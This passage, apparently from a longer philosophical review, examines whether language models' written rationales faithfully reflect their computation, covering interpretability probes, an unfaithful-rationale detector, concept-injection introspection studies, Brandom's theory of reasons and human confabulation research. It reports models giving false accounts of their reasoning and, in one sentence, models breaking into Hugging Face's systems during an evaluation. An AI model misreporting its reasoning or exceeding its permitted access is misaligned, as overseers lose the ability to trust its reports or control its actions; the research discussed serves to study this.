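A probe can look only for what researchers train it to find. In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable representations form a global workspace in language models*, which introduced a more open-ended method called the *Jacobian lens*. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, describe how it works. For each layer, researchers measure how a tiny change in the activations there would alter the activations at the final layer, for the current token and later ones. They average the results over many ordinary texts to get a table of numbers, J. To interpret a particular state h, they calculate

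lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

J translates the state into the form that the final layer uses. "Norm" and W are the model's usual last steps for scoring every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a list of words that the state makes the model more likely to write, now or later. In the Dallas example, the list would ideally include "Texas", although the model writes only "Austin".

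Because J is an average, the lens can misdescribe a state whose effects depend heavily on context. It may also miss a thought that takes a whole sentence to express, since it produces only a list of single words. The phrase "global workspace" comes from a theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes at once. This availability is close to what Block calls access consciousness. So the title, if right, bears on whether a model has access consciousness, not on whether it feels anything.

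In October 2026, Wang and colleagues released a detector of unfaithful rationales that they had built using the lens. They took pairs of rationales for the same question, one that others had labelled faithful and one labelled unfaithful, and found the words whose directions in the activations best separated the faithful rationales from the unfaithful ones. These included "provided", "statement" and "assess". The detector scores a new rationale by how strongly the activations match such words, and at which layers and stages of the text.

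Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and on unfaithful texts, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of rationales, the detector's balanced accuracy averaged 0.749 with activations from Qwen3-4B and 0.737 with those from Llama-3.1-8B. The best rival methods averaged 0.655 and 0.644, respectively. With Qwen3-4B, the detector's scores ranged from 0.852 on questions with misleading hints to 0.641 on biomedical questions.

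However, the detector mostly doesn't examine the computation that produced the rationale. Other models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote many of the texts. Wang and colleagues fed them into Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B and recorded those two models' activations as they read. These activations can show that a text never mentions a hint or that its argument is thin, but not what happened inside GPT-4o-mini. The detector may still be useful for spotting suspicious texts. To support the claim that it tracks how a model comes to produce an unfaithful rationale, researchers would need to run it on the model that writes the text, during the writing.

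### Can a model report its own states?

If models could observe their own activations, there would be less need for outside tools. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study that Anthropic first released in 2025, tested this by planting a concept in a model and asking whether it noticed. The method has four steps:

1. Record the model's activations when someone asks it about a word, such as "dust", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference represents the concept.
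2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the "dust" numbers to its activations while it answers.
4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought *before* it mentions dust, and then names dust correctly.

Without the last condition, a model could infer the rest from what it had already written about dust.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. In one failure, after an injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed". When it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

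The injection doesn't seem to simply make the model more inclined to answer yes. When Lindsey injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, the model didn't say yes any more often. But the model might still detect only that something is unusual, and then guess which concept was injected. Versions of Claude with less training in honesty sometimes reported thoughts that nobody had injected, and one of them most often named "apple" or "elephant". If a researcher had injected "apple", a guess like that would have been mistaken for introspection.

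Later experiments have tried to separate detecting an injected concept from naming it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeats the test on openly available models and examines their wrong guesses. It finds that the results depend heavily on the wording of the prompt, but also that there is evidence of introspection its controls can't explain. The prompt in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials contain an injection, so a model that guessed yes half the time would look like a fair detector if nobody checked the trials without one. The researchers therefore score detecting an injection separately from naming the right concept.

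*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tests models that process images as well as text, and directly separates reporting an injection from naming the injected concept. With a prompt adapted from Lindsey's, pushing the activations towards "yes" made the models report more injections but didn't help them name the concept. With another prompt, the same push restored correct reports. So a "yes" alone is poor evidence that a model has access to the content, though a missing report doesn't prove that it lacks access.

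The results of *Latent Introspection* (2026) are the hardest to explain as guessing. The researchers inject a concept during the first part of a conversation and remove it before asking about it. The text is the same with or without the injection, so it contains no clue. The model then picks one of nine concepts by giving its number in a freshly shuffled list, so merely being more likely to write "dust" wouldn't produce the right digit. Its choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, depending on the condition. Blind guessing would carry none, and perfect answers would carry about 3.17 if the nine concepts were equally common. Information about the concept must therefore have remained inside the model. The researchers don't claim that the model notices an injection and names the concept by the same mechanism. They accept that anomaly detection and a lingering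 trace of the concept could together explain both abilities.

Noticing an injected word is also different from knowing why one gave an answer. Another of Lindsey's experiments tests that knowledge more directly. He inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it didn't belong. When asked about it, Claude called it an accident. But when he also injected the concept of bread into Claude's activations before the reply, Claude accepted the word as intended. Its account therefore depended on its earlier internal state and not only on rereading the text. The account was still wrong, since Lindsey had supplied both the word and the apparent intention.

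### The text as working memory

Most tests of faithfulness treat a chain of thought as a report that could be true or false. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) argue in *State over Tokens* that this misunderstands the text's purpose. They compare the model to someone whose memory goes blank every ten seconds while solving a problem on a whiteboard. In each interval, the person can read the board, think, and add one word. The words are there to help the person continue, and an onlooker may misread them.

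In ordinary use, a language model likewise computes each new token from the text so far. The software usually stores activations from earlier steps to save time, but it could recompute them from the text, so the text contains all the information passed from one step to the next. *Latent Introspection* describes an exception, in which experimenters altered the activations without altering the text.

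Levy and colleagues illustrate the consequences with the Catalan numbers, which begin 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each number depends on the earlier ones, for example

42 = 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1

Suppose a program writes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, calculating each new number from all the earlier ones. The list shows the results but not the multiplications used to get them. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes, giving 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its calculations would work just as well, but anyone who took the written numbers at face value would be misled.

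The possibility that a model uses a private code doesn't show that it does. When Lanham and colleagues reworded a model's written reasoning, the model's accuracy hardly changed, which would be surprising if the exact words were a code. Levy and colleagues themselves suggest that training on ordinary language may incline models to use words in their ordinary sense. Their unqualified claim that the text is not a faithful explanation therefore goes further than the evidence, which varies with the model and the task.

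If the text is a working memory, "faithful" could mean that later steps use its entries as a reader would expect, as they did in Lanham and colleagues' puzzle about televisions, but it can't mean that the text describes the whole computation. Later steps can use an entry in this way even if the text doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

If the written rationale serves as working memory, it can leave out a hint and still be complete. The model can still read the user's question, so it can use a hint there without copying it out. But a person who relies on the rationale to learn why the model chose C will be misled.

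An explanation that a model gives a user after answering can be judged as a report of how it reached the answer. When asked how it had done a sum, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had carried the 1. It already had the answer by then, so the sentence couldn't have served as working memory for the sum. By contrast, if a model writes in its working that a bridge is closed, and its choice of route then depends on that sentence, the closure is more plausibly one of its reasons than anything it mentions only when the user asks.

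## Giving reasons, standing by them, and getting one's own reasons wrong

When people explain their actions, they can both report their thinking and say what they are prepared to defend. A doctor does both when she tells a patient that she prescribed a drug because he has asthma. One philosophical tradition treats the second role as primary. On this view, to have a reason is to have a certain standing among people who ask one another for reasons and give them.

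### The game of giving and asking for reasons

The tradition goes back to a 1956 essay by Wilfrid Sellars. He argued that when we call a state knowledge, we are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, rather than describing it as we might describe a headache. Robert Brandom later developed this idea into a detailed account of a game in which the moves are assertions.

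Suppose Nadia tells Tom that the library is open until eight tonight. "How do you know?" he asks. "It's Thursday," she says, "and it stays open late on Thursdays." Tom points out that today is a public holiday and that the library closes on public holidays. "Then I was wrong," says Nadia. "It's shut."

When Nadia says that the library is open until eight, she takes on a *commitment*. She has to accept what follows from her claim, for example that Tom could return a book at seven, and defend it if he asks. *Entitlement* is the right to make the claim, which she can get from evidence or another justification. Entitlement can also pass from one person to another. If Tom had believed her, he could have repeated the claim to a friend and referred any doubts to Nadia. Two claims are *incompatible* if commitment to one removes entitlement to the other. Once Nadia accepts that the library is closed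 for the holiday, she is no longer entitled to say that it is open until eight.

Players also keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements, which Brandom calls *scorekeeping*. Just before Tom mentions the holiday, he and Nadia keep different scores. Both count her as committed to her claim, but only she counts herself as entitled to it. Each player therefore needs a perspective, in the sense of a standpoint from which to keep score, but that standpoint doesn't have to involve any experience. A parrot that squawks "red" at red things has experiences but doesn't play, because it doesn't treat "red" as ruling out "green". Zombies who challenged, defended and withdrew claims as humans do would play as well as we do.

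This account explains being answerable for reasons better than it explains acting for them. Tariq may visit his aunt every Sunday only for the inheritance, yet say that he goes for her company and defend this whenever anyone asks. His commitments determine which reason he has to defend, even though that reason isn't why he visits.

*Making "Reasons" Explicit* (2009) argues that it is doubtful whether commitment is a normative notion at all, and that Brandom is wrong to compare commitment to obligation and entitlement to permission. If you are obliged to do something, you are normally permitted to do it, but people often commit themselves to claims they are not entitled to make. If being committed to a claim only means that other claims follow from it, a machine could keep track of commitments without being under any obligation.

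### Can a language model play?

Marchettoni (2025) argues in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons* that any AI system able to play Brandom's game belongs in Sellars's space of reasons. He adds that the extreme complexity of neural networks doesn't prevent systems based on them from being rational agents.

The opposite view was easier to defend when the usual examples were programs that recommend books. A customer can't ask a list of suggestions why she would enjoy a novel, or argue with it, as she could with a bookseller. A language model will defend its suggestion, and may drop it when she says that she hates ghost stories. It can also keep track of what she has said, so if she mentions a nut allergy and later asks for a marzipan recipe, it may point out that marzipan contains almonds.

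Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that this is scorekeeping. He thinks only the human side of such a conversation keeps score. On his account, people decide whether an output is correct and answer for what happens when someone acts on it, and an output has no standing unless a person takes it up. More capable models would not change this, but they would make it easier to forget. *Commentary on LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons* similarly describes what models write as simulations of assertion, and concludes that sophisticated behaviour alone can't make a system a participant.

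Fenoglio thinks a model lacks a position, not an ability. To undertake a commitment, it would have to belong to a practice in which others can challenge and penalise it and it bears the consequences. He thinks no behaviour could prove that it belongs to such a practice, so experiments on whether models can report their internal states are irrelevant. He leaves open whether future institutions could give AI systems such a position.

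That makes having reasons depend partly on how others treat you, which is hard to accept. A chess player excluded from a tournament has no standing in it, but she still has reasons for her moves when she plays in the park. Courts in the American slave states refused to let enslaved people testify against white people, but enslaved people still had reasons for what they said and did. Fenoglio could reply that they held one another to account even where the courts ignored them. But he would still have to explain why being held to account gives someone reasons, when it could just be a sensible way to treat someone who already has them.

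Fenoglio's argument about responsibility is stronger. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. Fenoglio points out that people had set the goal and the permissions, and that human institutions had to answer for the breach. But this doesn't show that the models lacked reasons. Parents answer for a window that their child breaks, even though the child may have had a reason for throwing the ball.

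Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, gives a different argument that models cannot commit themselves to anything. Keshet argues that a commitment requires thoughts that are about something *for the thinker*. Someone who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't one is mistaken, but a thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is only faulty, because its reading is about the temperature only for the people who use it. Keshet thinks language models are like the thermometer because they have learned statistical patterns in text. Keshet also thinks that picking tokens at random is not making a choice.

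Keshet is right that random selection isn't choice, but a defender of AI reasons doesn't have to claim that it is. The rest of Keshet's argument conflicts with Brandom's order of explanation. Brandom explains what a claim is about by its role in the game of giving and asking for reasons, including what supports it and what it rules out. If Brandom is right, Keshet can't first establish that a model's words are about nothing and then use this to exclude the model from the game.

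If models can't commit themselves, this may also affect people who rely on them. *The Testimony Gap* (Sparrow and colleagues, 2025) draws on Brandom to argue that if machines can't be responsible, their outputs can serve as reasons for belief only in limited circumstances. When Tom repeats something Nadia told him, he can refer doubters to her. If he heard it from a model that can't be responsible for what it says, he can't pass on the responsibility in the same way. He can still rely on the model's record, as he would with a thermometer, but then he needs evidence that the record is good.

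### What would show that a system is committed?

In *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose*, Muhammad applies Brandom's standard to a short answer by Claude Sonnet about whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. He asks whether the model is giving reasons or only producing text that resembles reasons. A single answer is unlikely to settle this, because the difference between a commitment and mere wording mostly shows later, when circumstances change or somebody objects.

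Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, proposes a test based on what happens later. Being committed to a norm isn't the same as always following it. Someone can be committed to flying less and still fly too often, as long as she accepts criticism and tries to do better. The test has three steps:

1. Choose a norm or goal, and identify something that limits how well the system can meet it, such as memory, time or misleading information.
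2. Tighten or loosen that limit.
3. See whether the system switches to whatever method is now the best available to it.

Fleig-Goldstein calls the ability to do this *meta-reflection*, and claims that a system has a commitment if and only if it has this ability. A chess program might use a rule of thumb that works well when the program can look five moves ahead. If it keeps using that rule when it can look fifty moves ahead and a better one is available, it lacks meta-reflection.

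Commitments can be stronger or weaker. Suppose Ada, a vegan, eats meat only if she is starving, while Bill does so if he is starving or if a restaurant offers nothing else. Ada's commitment is stronger because anything that would defeat it would also defeat Bill's, but not the other way round. Cora eats meat only to avoid offending a host. Her commitment can't be ranked against Ada's, because each would survive a situation that defeats the other.

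The test can also distinguish weakness of will from a rule with an exception. Two vegans eat meat on a desert island. One thinks this is wrong, and the other thinks survival justifies it. If a drug gave them more self-control, the first might stop, but the second would carry on.

Fleig-Goldstein concludes that some language models have real but limited commitments. GPT-3 would correctly answer that 3 + 3 = 6, then agree that it was 7 when a user "corrected" it, whereas GPT-4 stuck to 6. This is limited evidence, since the models are old and the sum is very easy. Sticking to an answer also doesn't establish a commitment to truth, because a model with that commitment would change its answer when given a good argument. A better experiment would have users object equally forcefully with arguments of varying quality, and check whether the model changes its answer only when the argument is good.

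The claim that meta-reflection is sufficient for commitment also has a problem. A heroin addict may find a new dealer when the old one goes to prison, and a cheaper supply when he runs out of money, while believing that he ought not to take heroin. Fleig-Goldstein could call this a limited commitment, because the addict would stop if he had more self-control, but it seems wrong to call it a commitment at all. The addict's resourcefulness shows that he is pursuing something, not that he treats it as a norm.

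### When people get their own reasons wrong

People can sincerely defend a reason that had nothing to do with what they did. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which 52 shoppers judged the quality of four pairs of nylon stockings that were in fact identical. About 40% chose the pair at the far right and 12% the pair at the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly all denied that it had made a difference.

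In another experiment, people memorised pairs of words and then answered apparently unrelated questions. Those who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across several word pairs, the share of expected answers rose from about 10% to 20%. People tended to explain their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by working out what would plausibly have caused it, much as an observer would. Claude 3.5 Haiku may have done something similar when it explained how it had done a sum by describing the method children learn at school.

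Later critics questioned whether the shoppers were wrong about their reasons. Ben Newell and David Shanks argued in 2014 that position may have affected the choice only indirectly. If shoppers looked at the stockings from left to right and switched whenever the next pair seemed at least as good, they would tend to choose a pair on the right. Position would then explain the pattern, but a shopper who said her pair seemed the best could have been right about why she chose it. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon had argued in 1980 that people report their thoughts more reliably during a task than when asked afterwards about causes they may never have noticed.

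In *choice blindness*, people fail to notice that they have been given something other than what they chose, and may even give reasons for choosing it. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of face photographs and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. In three of the trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the face they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps, even counting those they mentioned only afterwards. Some gave reasons that could not have been behind the original choice. One man said that he liked earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any.

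This shows that people can sincerely invent a reason, but not that they were ignorant of their reasons in the ordinary trials, where they were shown the face they had chosen. Participants who missed a swap were wrong about which face they had picked, so they were trying to explain a choice they had never made. The faces also belonged to strangers and nothing depended on the choice, so the result may not extend to choices people care about.

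The best-known case involves a teenager called P.S., whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of his brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s, Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed a chicken's claw to his left hemisphere, which controlled his speech, and a snowy scene to his right. When they asked him to choose related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. He explained that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The snow was the more likely reason he chose the shovel, but his left hemisphere had not seen it.

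P.S. was an unusual patient, and a few striking remarks can't show how often healthy people do this. Researchers also disagree about how divided such patients are. The two patients Yair Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested could report, in words or with either hand, that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view, but they couldn't compare things on opposite sides of it.

These studies show that people sometimes confabulate, but not how often, because the experimenters designed situations in which people were likely to misstate their reasons. Researchers do the same with language models when they plant hints.

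### Are people as opaque as machines?

John Zerilli and colleagues use evidence of this kind to argue that critics hold AI to a double standard, since we usually accept people's stated reasons even though people often make them up afterwards.

The argument is a good reply to anyone who demands that an explanation list every cause. But the evidence that people are often wrong about their reasons doesn't show that they are wrong as often as machines are, or in the same ways. The philosopher Uwe Peters also thinks the argument overlooks how people bring their later conduct into line with the reasons they give. If a manager says that she rejected someone for lack of experience, her colleagues expect her to apply the same standard next time, and criticise her if she doesn't. Her statement can therefore become a better guide to her decisions than it was when she made it. Philosophers call this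 *mindshaping*.

Peters cites later studies of choice blindness. People who had defended a face they hadn't chosen tended to pick it when they saw the same pair again. In a study by Thomas Strandberg and colleagues, people received false feedback about their own political views. Many accepted it, and their views were still different a week later, especially if they had given reasons for them.

These results show that people stick to a choice they think they made, but not necessarily to the reason they gave for it. The man who liked earrings might choose the same woman again because he remembers her as his choice. To test whether his stated reason affects his choices, an experimenter would have to show him new faces and see whether he now prefers those with earrings. Peters also argues that people seldom accuse one another of acting inconsistently with their stated reasons, so those reasons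 must be fairly reliable. But people may not notice inconsistencies, particularly when each decision looks reasonable by itself.

A 2005 study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen suggests that Peters is partly right. Participants evaluated a man and a woman for the job of police chief. One applicant was streetwise and the other well educated, and participants tended to give more weight to whichever strengths the man had. When participants had to commit to criteria before learning about the applicants, the bias disappeared. So people adjust their reasons to fit a decision, but stating a standard in advance can keep them from doing so.

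The contrast with machines is clearest in the case Peters has in mind, where a separate program explains the outputs of a black box. Suppose a program for predicting reoffending relies on ethnicity, and the explaining program cites age because the two are correlated in the records. The explanation can't influence the predicting program, so it remains false until a person corrects it. A judge who wrongly cited age could start deciding by age afterwards, but that wouldn't help the defendant whose ethnicity had already counted against him or make the judge's original explanation true.

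A language model is different because its own rationale can affect what it writes next. When Lanham and colleagues altered a figure in a model's working, the text that followed changed. So the kind of feedback that Peters finds missing does exist, at least within a conversation. It normally ends with the conversation unless software saves the text, whereas the people in the political study kept their new views for a week.

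Holding oneself to a reason is different from feedback, and existing experiments don't establish that models do it. Arcuschin and colleagues found some conflicting rationales, but the models answered the questions separately. Lindsey's experiment with the word "bread" comes closer to choice blindness, but it tested whether Claude would accept an output as its own rather than whether it would stand by a reason.

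In a more direct test, researchers would ask a model to choose between two job applicants and explain its choice. Half the time, they would replace the stated reason with a different one before asking about new applicants. If the model's later choices followed whichever reason was in the text, stated reasons would be shaping its conduct. The researchers could then check whether the model noticed and corrected a departure from the stated reason, and whether it gave up the reason when someone showed that it was a bad one.

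Peters also argues that a person's opaque judgments can have good reasons behind them. A doctor may recognise an illness at a glance because she spent years learning to check for its symptoms one by one, even if she can no longer list them. He contrasts this with machine learning, in which a system finds correlations on its own. The contrast is weaker for language models, whose training includes many explanations written by people and, usually, ratings of the models' own answers. But training on good explanations doesn't guarantee that a model uses them.

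### What a false rationale implies

An unfaithful rationale shows that the model didn't act on the reason it stated, but it may still have acted on another reason. If a model cites a closed bridge but recommends a detour only because the user likes the other road, the user's preference may be its reason, and a good one. Similarly, a model that follows a professor's hint without mentioning it may be responding to expert testimony, which is often a good reason to believe something.

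Sometimes the hidden influence is much less plausible as a reason. If a model chooses an option because it came first in the list, the option's position explains the choice but doesn't count in favour of it. That would be evidence that this answer had a cause but no motivating reason, but it would not show that the model never answers for a reason. If giving a false account of a choice showed that, the shoppers who praised their stockings would never act for reasons either.

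The comparison with people doesn't prove that models have reasons. We credit the shoppers with reasons because of everything else they do, such as taking faulty stockings back to the shop, and we would need separate evidence to say the same of a model. People who confabulate sincerely believe their false accounts, so calling a model's false rationale "confabulation" assumes that the model has beliefs, which is in dispute.

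Even a faithful rationale doesn't prove that a model has reasons. A thermostat could print "Room below 18°C, boiler on" every time it switched on the heating. The message would accurately state the cause, but few people would think that printing it gave the thermostat a reason. Graff objects that explaining what caused an output doesn't show what counted in its favour from the system's own perspective. That objection would therefore apply even if every rationale were faithful.

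A reason that played no part in a decision can still guide later ones. If a model says it recommended a route because a bridge was closed, when the closure hadn't affected its choice, it might still avoid the bridge when planning the journey home and recommend it again when the user says it has reopened. The closure would then be guiding its advice, although its explanation of the first recommendation would still be false.
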